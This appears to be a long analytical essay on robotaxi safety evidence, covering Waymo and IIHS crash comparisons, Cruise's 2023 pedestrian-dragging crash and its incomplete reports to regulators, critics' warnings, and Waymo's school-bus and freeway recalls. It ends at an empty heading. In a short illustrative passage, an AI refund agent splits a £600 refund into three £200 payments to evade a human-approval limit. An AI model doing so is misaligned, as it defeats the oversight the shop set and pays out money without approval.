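Zhao and colleagues warn that a seemingly cautious assumption can be optimistic. After a fatal crash, for instance, the least favourable prior assumption may be that the car was almost perfect, because such a car would be unlikely to cause a death. They also give a new software version or a new city its own unknown failure rate, so the assessor has to justify a belief about how that rate relates to the old one.

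### Waymo's record

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash counts alone cannot show which system is riskier, because a bigger fleet has more opportunities to crash. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its cars' crashes over those miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

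| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, luck could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's count, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the method, and the company chose the benchmarks.

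The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report contacts too minor for most people to report, the researchers read 736 crash descriptions from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

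Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, doubted that the sample was large enough. It was large enough for crashes of all kinds. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. Hughes's doubt is reasonable for rarer outcomes. Only three of the crashes involved cyclists, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

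A more serious doubt is whether the researchers counted the right crashes. Waymo filed 372 driverless crash reports in the sample, and counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The result therefore depends on excluding most of them. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 reports. As a rough test, 16% of the excluded crashes across all companies had some police involvement. If that share applies to Waymo and every such crash should have counted, its rate rises to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

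The human benchmark matters just as much. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS arrived at about 1.3. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their area includes Oakland and other surrounding cities. Waymo's reasons are good, but the fivefold difference shows how much the choice of benchmark can affect the comparison. Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of even the lower human rate. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that might never reach a police report.

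Some of the safety benefit of driverless cars comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering several companies, found that 28% of driverless crashes in one sample caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a strong answer on how often its cars crash, but it does not show how much safer a passenger is.

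Outsiders have therefore confirmed the direction and rough size of Waymo's result, but only up to the end of 2024, which covers less than a fifth of the mileage Waymo now reports. They also rely on Waymo for that mileage and for the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort such descriptions and checked its output against other fields in the reports. Those fields identified 26 crashes in which the driverless vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' accounts. IIHS's three human readers may have been less influenced by the companies' framing, but they read the same kind of text.

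### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and its site groups deaths with serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are very close to the 275 million from the formula, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, the system does not change and the comparison is with the national average for all roads. At the national rates, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. With numbers that small, one or two deaths more or fewer would change the conclusion.

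Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. At the human rate in their data, we would expect about 1.1 of those cars to have been in a fatal crash, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record.

The indirect evidence is better. Fewer serious injuries should mean fewer deaths, and the cars have no drunk drivers and don't speed. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulator. Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, which weakens Bishop's inference from crashes to deaths. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless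 crashes than of human ones, and that driverless vehicles are seldom the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes. Both differences seem likely to reduce deaths. A lower death rate is therefore probable, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Tesla and the missing mileage

None of this applies to other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Hughes names Tesla and Zoox among the companies the institute could not study for this reason.

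Tesla's published safety reports have typically given the number of miles driven per crash while its driver-assistance software is on and a person is supervising. This measures the person and the software together. If the person prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel, the software's figure improves, so the figure can't show how safe the software would be with nobody in the driver's seat. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on. Unless a comparison matches the type of road and the age of the cars, it may mostly reflect the lower crash rate per mile on motorways than on city streets and the better protection that new cars provide. An official claim that Tesla's steering software had cut crashes by 40% was disputed after outsiders obtained the underlying data.

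Miles per crash is also an awkward unit because equal increases don't reduce crashes equally. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over a given distance, but going from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only 25%.

Waymo's record is no evidence about the safety of Tesla's driverless taxis, and Tesla's record with supervised driving is weak evidence. Without data on Tesla's driverless mileage and enough detail about each crash to tell a minor scrape from a serious collision, outsiders cannot repeat IIHS's analysis of Waymo for Tesla.

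### The cost of waiting

Requiring more proof can also lead to deaths, because if a driverless car is already safer than a human driver, each year of further testing means more people die in crashes that it would have avoided. Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written the mileage study, and David Groves estimated this effect in 2017 by comparing a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model with 500 scenarios for how the cars arrive, spread and improve. Over about 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over 30 years, it saved more lives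 in every combination they explored, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

This is the best argument against waiting for near-perfect cars, and delay should not be treated as the safe option. But the estimate assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day of release. By the arithmetic above, a test fleet would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a 10% lower death rate, and no test fleet will drive that far. A regulator who adopts the 10% rule is in practice relying on simulation, data on less serious crashes and the developer's judgement. If the developer is overconfident, the regulator may allow cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers and not find out for years.

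The estimate also depends on the cars improving after release, and on road use speeding up that improvement. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered 1% of that and were 10% safer, they would save around 43 lives a year at the 2022 death rate, or nearly 390 if they were 90% safer. Most of the hundreds of thousands of lives saved in the model therefore depend on later, better cars in much larger numbers. If a developer could make the same improvements with a small fleet and good simulation, a slower launch would cause far fewer extra deaths.

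Driverless miles must also replace human-driven miles to reduce total crashes. Waymo argues that its service would raise the total only if it increased overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This calculation is wrong, but the correct figure for replaced trips is more favourable to Waymo. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before total crashes rose. However, a trip that would otherwise have been made by bus replaces no car journey, and each mile adds some risk. Total crashes can also fall while risk shifts from one group of road users to another.

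Finally, the public has to tolerate the early crashes. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to damage confidence and shut down whole programmes. One was Uber's in Tempe. In the other, in 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. An early launch that ends this way can delay the safer cars that were supposed to justify it. The case against waiting is therefore much stronger for Waymo, whose lower injury rate outsiders have checked, than for a company that won't say how far its cars have driven.

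## How warnings from outside critics are dismissed

A company that won't say how far its cars have driven limits what its critics can prove. A tram driver who finds a driverless taxi stopped on the tracks can report when and where it happened, but not how often it happens, which version of the software was running, or whether the company has since fixed the fault. The company knows all this, and it decides whether to act on her warning, answer it with evidence or set it aside.

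A company that controls the safety data can easily dismiss a critic's warning. It can call one report an anecdote and 100 reports an unrepresentative sample. If the critic calculates a rate, the company can object that she used the wrong mileage. These objections may all be correct, but only the company has the figures needed to check them. San Francisco faced most of these objections in its dispute over Cruise's driverless taxis.

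### San Francisco's complaints

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. The city counted 13 of its cars in that month's stoppage, described earlier. CBS News reported that a third of the 28 emergency calls about Cruise cars that summer were about several cars stalled at once. The city admitted that it lacked reliable data on how often this happened, and Cruise declined to comment.

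Cruise's first permit for paid rides covered 30 cars, at night and outside downtown. In December 2022 it applied to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, starting with 100 cars and adding more at its own discretion, according to a protest by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The application went to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services.

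By then the city had 92 reports of unplanned stops from seven months of emergency calls, most involving Cruise. One car had obstructed a fire engine on its way to a major fire, and another had run over a fire hose in use. The city wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the road at rush hour, let the fleet grow in steps, and publish performance data before each expansion. The city did not object to driverless taxis in general. In January 2023 SFMTA and two other city bodies declined to oppose a similar permit for Waymo, which they said had sought the city's advice for several years.

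According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), staff ruled the protest invalid because it raised policy objections and would reopen a decision from 2020. That decision required Cruise to submit a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers but set no threshold for how well the cars had to perform, so running over hoses would not make the plan incomplete.

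Cruise replied in writing that the cars' technical performance was a matter for the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which permits them on public roads, and traffic violations for the city. The city countered that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against driverless cars. Even if Cruise was right about each agency's powers, its answer gave the city no data about the incidents.

The city then submitted more incidents and its own estimate that Cruise's cars had injury crashes far more often than human drivers. The commission called the incidents "anecdotes" and objected that the estimate relied on only about 790,000 miles and compared city streets with a national average. These were fair criticisms, but the small sample also undermined the commission's finding that Cruise had a good safety record. Even if Cruise had driven all 790,000 miles without an injury crash, the formula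 for failure-free testing would give an upper bound of 3/0.79, or 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so the data could not show that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

The commission also conceded that its reporting rules might not reveal emerging safety problems. Cruise had claimed confidentiality for its quarterly reports, and nobody required it to count the times its cars obstructed emergency crews. In a later request for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) said its analysis therefore depended on "happenstance reports" from the public and city workers. The commission had started work on better reporting rules in May but voted on the expansion before finishing them.

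Three days before the vote, at a hearing on 7 August 2023, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that her staff had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. Cars had blocked fire stations and driven into emergency scenes. To move one, firefighters had to telephone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car window, and most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Nicholson said that a fire can double in size in one minute. Cruise disclosed for the first time that it had sent staff to retrieve stalled cars 177 times, and that each retrieval took 14 minutes on average. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later described such an incident as a 15-minute traffic delay.

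The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. Mission Local (2023) reported that the dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted to wait until November for specific plans to keep the cars from interfering at emergency scenes. One of the three in favour had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. All three argued that the company had met the existing rules.

The next day ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district. Cruise first said a music festival more than four miles away had overloaded the phone network, then blamed interference by a pedestrian. Within a week another car had driven into wet concrete and another had hit a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. In September two members of Congress asked NHTSA to collect more detailed data (Office of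 Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023).

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a downtown street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car's software classified the collision as a side impact, according to a company statement quoted in TipRanks' *GM's Cruise accepts Quinn Emanuel's conclusions on October 2 incident*, and did not detect her underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It could have continued for up to 100 feet. Luu explains in notes on the official account that it stopped early because a wheel spinning against her leg registered as a faulty wheel sensor.

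Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) published the report. The firm found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging by 3:45 am, and that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew before the day's briefings began.

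| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed or said | How it handled the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip ending at about the moment of impact | Told them that the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | Did not mention it |
| NHTSA | The full video, over a connection that kept failing; later a copy of the file and a written report | Did not mention it in the meeting or the report |
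| DMV and highway patrol | A video, again with connection problems | Did not mention it |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without technical problems | Discussed it when officials asked |

Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV saw. It concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car without mentioning the Nissan. The leaders assumed regulators would watch the video and ask questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing record a company lawyer's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly", but the team planned only what to say if asked about it.

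Cruise also dismissed a warning it knew to be true. On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, as Aaron Peskin, a city politician, had told him. Cruise had the video but decided not to respond, to avoid more coverage. Cruise's own safety staff and engineers had asked on 3 October whether to take the fleet off the road until they could fix the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He was right that such crashes were rare, since the woman was the first pedestrian injured by a Cruise car in more than five million miles, but that gives little reassurance when the fault will recur under the same conditions. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems a month later.

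The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Vogt resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and its parent, and it interviewed no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report, which would be odd if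 it was trying to hide the dragging. But it also left the dragging out of a second report ten days after the crash.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to three years of compliance reporting. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. The state commission could also have fined it $1.5 million but settled for $112,500. Cruise had offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The penalties were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise, and losing the permit did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

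### What the warnings predicted

San Francisco had mainly warned that stalled cars would block emergency crews and public transport. In the October crash, the woman's worst injuries may have come from a car that moved when it should have stayed still, so the crash does not prove that the city was right. A developer that responded to the city's complaints by making its cars pull over more readily to clear the road could have made this kind of accident more likely.

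A different vote in August would not necessarily have prevented the crash either. Cruise already had permission to offer free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Without the expansion, it could not have charged for a ride downtown at 9:29 pm, but the car could still have been there.

The city's specific predictions have been more accurate. The August stoppages were the kind of event it had described, although its reports alone can't show whether such stoppages had become more frequent per mile. In a letter that month, San Francisco (2023) also asked NHTSA to investigate how driverless fleets would cope with power outages. The warning concerned Cruise, but it applied to any fleet that relied on remote staff. In December 2025, an outage in the city stopped Waymo's cars and blocked traffic. Two months later, Waymo's safety chief told senators that the company had made many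 changes to its software, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*.

The city was also right that regulators knew too little. SFMTA and its partners had written that summer that neither they nor the commission could properly evaluate the cars with the data companies had to provide. In October the DMV had to learn the most important fact about the crash from another agency.

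### Missy Cummings and her critics

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, is an engineer who studies how people work with automated machines. In late 2021 she agreed to become senior safety adviser to NHTSA. She set out her technical case in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article she wrote for IEEE Spectrum soon after she left the agency.

Cummings argues that automation moves human error from driving to writing software, where it is harder to find. Her best example is a Cruise car that drove into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear would be, and had rejected laser readings that showed its actual position. She also describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, and cites 758 complaints to NHTSA about it in two Tesla models. She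 warns that a fleet could block streets if it lost contact with its remote staff. She recommends more government oversight and calls it irresponsible to demand a ban.

When the government announced Cummings's appointment, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that her record was extremely biased against the company. Thousands of people signed a petition against her. Cummings writes that she took the job despite threats to her physical safety. Her opponents' one substantial objection was that she sat on the board of Veoneer, a vehicle sensor supplier with a commercial interest in how carmakers designed their systems. That was a good reason to check her claims and keep her away from decisions affecting Veoneer, but it has no bearing on whether NHTSA received 758 complaints.

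Cummings's broader argument has held up less well. Because complex software is so prone to error, she disputed the claim that driverless cars would be safer than human drivers. The IIHS comparison found that Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, though their software still makes errors. *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by February 2026 federal agencies were investigating a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school and others that had driven past school buses. New kinds of error can appear even as the total number of crashes falls, so neither Cummings's examples nor a developer's average crash rate refutes the other.

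Cummings, still a critic, says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that no car is truly self-driving because remote operators watch over all of them. She cites the San Francisco outage as an example of what this dependence can cause. Her team recently drove cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. She reports that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect the dummy, a claim a manufacturer could check by repeating the test.

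She also tells the magazine that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This is inaccurate. A trained network normally gives the same output probabilities for the same input, and the variation comes mainly from a separate step that picks words at random according to those probabilities. An engineer could use this mistake to dismiss everything else she says, but her practical concern that such systems can fail unpredictably in unfamiliar situations doesn't depend on it.

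### Good reasons to discount a critic

Some critics deserve less weight than others. Dan O'Dowd, who has paid for advertisements attacking Tesla's driving software, runs a company that sells software to the car industry. Taxi drivers stand to lose their income, and a drivers' alliance joined protests against Waymo's expansion in 2024. SFMTA runs buses and streetcars that compete with robotaxis for passengers. A critic's knowledge can be out of date, because a fault may be fixed within months. Critics also make mistakes with data. In *Tech Group Urges SF to Update Human Driver Crash Data* (2023), the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress complained that the city's own figures for human drivers were not current, which made any comparison harder.

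Supporters have interests too. The commission received 39 letters backing Cruise's expansion, some from technology lobby groups and others from organisations of blind and disabled people who hoped for better transport. An interest on either side is a reason to check a claim before relying on it. Conflicts of interest are unlikely to explain firefighters' reports of cars running over their hoses.

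False alarms are a more serious problem, because investigating them takes engineers away from other safety work. A warning is worth investigating if the chance p that it reveals a preventable harm, multiplied by the cost L of that harm, exceeds the cost c of the investigation:

p × L > c, or p > c/L

If an investigation costs $2,000 and the harm would cost $5 million, the company should investigate any warning with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being right. San Francisco had logged almost 600 incidents by June 2023. Investigating all of them at $2,000 each would cost about $1.2 million, and preventing a single $5 million harm would save more than four times that amount.

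But the developer may bear only part of the cost. If a delayed ambulance costs the patient's family $5 million and the developer $50,000, the developer's own threshold rises to 1 in 25. It could then ignore most warnings without misjudging any probabilities.

### A fair test of a warning

Under a fair procedure, the critic would describe a specific failure, with times and places, and say what evidence would show that she was wrong. The developer would answer in writing within a fixed period, say 30 days. It would state how often the failure had occurred, over how many miles or encounters, and in which software versions. If it had fixed the fault, it would supply the test results. It could give confidential logs to the regulator alone and publish a single answer to repeated complaints.

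The regulator would also have to define what counts as a failure. Cruise's figure of 177 retrievals used the company's own definition, which excluded cars it moved remotely. For the fire department, the useful figure would have been the share of encounters with emergency scenes in which a car got in the way. If the developer had never counted such encounters, the regulator could limit its fleet until the developer started counting them.

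No regulator of driverless cars or advanced AI appears to require all this. The California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise answer the city with arguments about jurisdiction. It has kept to the same approach, and its *Draft Resolution TL-19150* upheld its staff's finding that protests against Waymo by several cities and the taxi drivers lacked valid grounds. Under US federal law, anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a vehicle defect. The agency is supposed to decide within 120 days and must publish its reasons if it refuses, but the manufacturer does not have to answer the petitioner.

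Coroners in England and Wales provide a closer precedent. A coroner who believes that action could prevent future deaths must report the concern to whoever can act on it, including private companies. The recipient has 56 days to explain in writing what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The rule does not require supporting data, and it normally applies only after somebody has died.

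## Harms that safety assessments leave out

A developer can respond to every warning it receives and still miss a harm that its assessment was not designed to measure. The scope of an assessment determines whose injuries count, where and over what period, and whether the assessors study one car or a whole fleet. If a driverless taxi delays a tram without injuring anyone, a count of injuries omits the delay, however often it happens.

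American carmakers once defined safety in their own favour. Kroll and colleagues recall that the industry used to blame crashes on bad driving, weak enforcement and poorly engineered roads, none of which a car designer controls. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader argued for counting two harms that carmakers and regulators had dismissed: injuries to pedestrians and the "second collision", when a crash throws people against the inside of their own car. Seat belts greatly reduce injuries from the second collision, but designers had little reason to fit them while drivers took the blame.

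The choice of what to measure can also exclude a harm without anyone noticing. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others of a model that selected American patients for extra care, using their medical costs as a measure of illness. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias, but testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Consulting the patients might have. A 2025 study that Kroll and colleagues also cite found that AI companies in the United States mostly consult outsiders late, and seldom consult affected people who aren't users.

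### Good components and unsafe systems

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is an emergent property. It depends on how the parts of a system interact, including the people who run it, so nobody can establish it by examining the parts one at a time. A benchmark, a standard set of scored test tasks, measures how a model performs under conditions that somebody thought of in advance. It provides little evidence about what happens once a company connects the model to its customers and its bank account.

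A shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and its payment software rejects any payment above £200 unless a person approves it. When a customer is owed £600, the agent makes three payments of £200. This resolves the complaint, and each payment is within the software's limit, but the shop has paid out £600 without anyone's approval.

One such case is enough to show that component tests cannot guarantee safety, but Kroll and colleagues don't estimate how often sound components combine badly. They draw their lessons from disasters, without a comparison group of organisations that had the same rushed schedules but no accident. Some of their examples also fit poorly. The security update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 was itself badly formatted, so that failure began with a defective component.

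Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about remedies. Few researchers have checked whether documenting AI systems makes them safer, and no one has settled whether STAMP, Leveson's method of tracing hazards through everyone who controls a system, works for AI. Their best precedent is site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. But companies already have a reason to prevent outages, which cost them money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues accept that the pressure has to come from outside.

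They also hold that a system that causes harm is unsafe, however well it performs. Taken literally, this would make every car unsafe, and it would not help a regulator choose between a robotaxi and a more dangerous human driver. The regulator would still need injury rates, which depend on whom the assessor counts.

### An invented example of transferred risk

The figures in this example are invented. A driverless fleet replaces a city's human drivers and covers the same distance each year.

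| People injured in a year | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 300 | 180 | 40% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 120 | 20% more |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 25% fewer |

The company can truthfully announce 25% fewer injuries. The fleet would also pass the EU's test of overall risk, though perhaps not the draft British test of disproportionate risk to one group.

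Statistical tests can easily miss the rise in pedestrian injuries. The total fell by 100, almost four times the standard deviation of the difference (√700, or about 26). Pedestrian injuries rose by 20, only 1.35 times the standard deviation (√220, or about 15). If the true risk to pedestrians had not changed, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 9% of the time. An assessor who requires 95% confidence would therefore report a clear improvement overall and no significant change for pedestrians.

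The total also gives all injuries equal weight. If the average pedestrian injury is w times as serious as the average injury inside a vehicle, total harm changes by 20w − 120, so it rises when w is greater than 6.

A utilitarian would accept the fleet if the injuries were about equally serious, because 100 fewer people get hurt and it does not matter who they are. Others reach the same conclusion by looking at each person's prospects. Someone who rides and walks about as much as the average resident faces a lower overall risk and would choose the fleet in advance. This argument fails for a child who walks to school and never rides, since her risk rises 20% and she gains nothing.

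Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether any affected person could reasonably reject the arrangement. They do not simply add up many people's gains to outweigh one person's complaint. The passengers chose the service and benefit from it, while the child neither chose it nor benefits. But a veto on any increase in risk would give up 120 avoided injuries to prevent 20, and it would block many ordinary changes to roads.

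In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving required driverless cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers, and also said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission wrote the second rule for unavoidable crashes, so applying it to yearly injury rates requires further argument.

A more practical test is whether the developer could remove the increase with a reasonable amount of delay or expense. Suppose the cars could bring pedestrian injuries back to 100 by slowing down near crossings, which would add a minute to each trip. The company could not defend the 20 extra injuries by pointing to the 120 it had prevented, because it could have prevented the 120 without causing the 20. Kroll and colleagues warn that standards of this kind can make a risk look controlled when financial pressure has merely raised the tolerance for it.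 That is a reason for someone other than the developer to decide how much delay or expense is reasonable. Nobody can apply the test unless the developer publishes injuries separately for each group.

Waymo, however, claims 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026).

### Robotaxi incidents in 2025 and 2026

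A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus appears in injury statistics only if it hits someone. In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained how its cars came to do this. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With both in place, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. The older feature had not caused this before the release, so the case illustrates Kroll and colleagues' argument better than some of their own examples do.

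Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations that November after software updates. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and Waymo refused. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

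Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving software alone would have recorded only that the car stopped, not the worker's mistake.

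Five other vehicles passed the same bus. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says that the company's cars behave better around school buses than people do, and notes that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. He may be right, but two dozen violations by a small fleet can't be compared with 10,000 by a whole city without dividing each figure by the number of times a vehicle met a stopped bus.

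In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. The total is not public, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was already almost a year long. Even if the fix had halved the monthly rate, most of the incidents could still have come after it.

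In Santa Monica on 23 January, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the road near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison begins when the girl comes into view, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. Blad reports that NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

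Another recall involved freeway construction zones. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had added precautions. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software. The report describes the danger as a greater potential for collisions and does not mention road workers.

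Delays to emergency crews are harder to count. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything doesn't have to be reported. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to fix the problem. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports his point that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to move cars. NHTSA also plans to define driving skills that every automated vehicle must have, with tests for each, before President Trump's term ends.

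Statistics for individual cars can also fail to show the danger of a whole fleet stopping at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 stalls once every 1,000 hours on average. If the stalls are independent, one car stops about every ten hours. If all the cars stall together, the whole fleet stops about every six weeks. The stall rate per car is the same in both cases, but only the simultaneous stall can block a city centre.

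The power failure that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025 came closer to the second case. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the missing traffic lights confused the cars. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, a delay that a test of one car at one dark junction would not have produced.

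### The Hugging Face break-in

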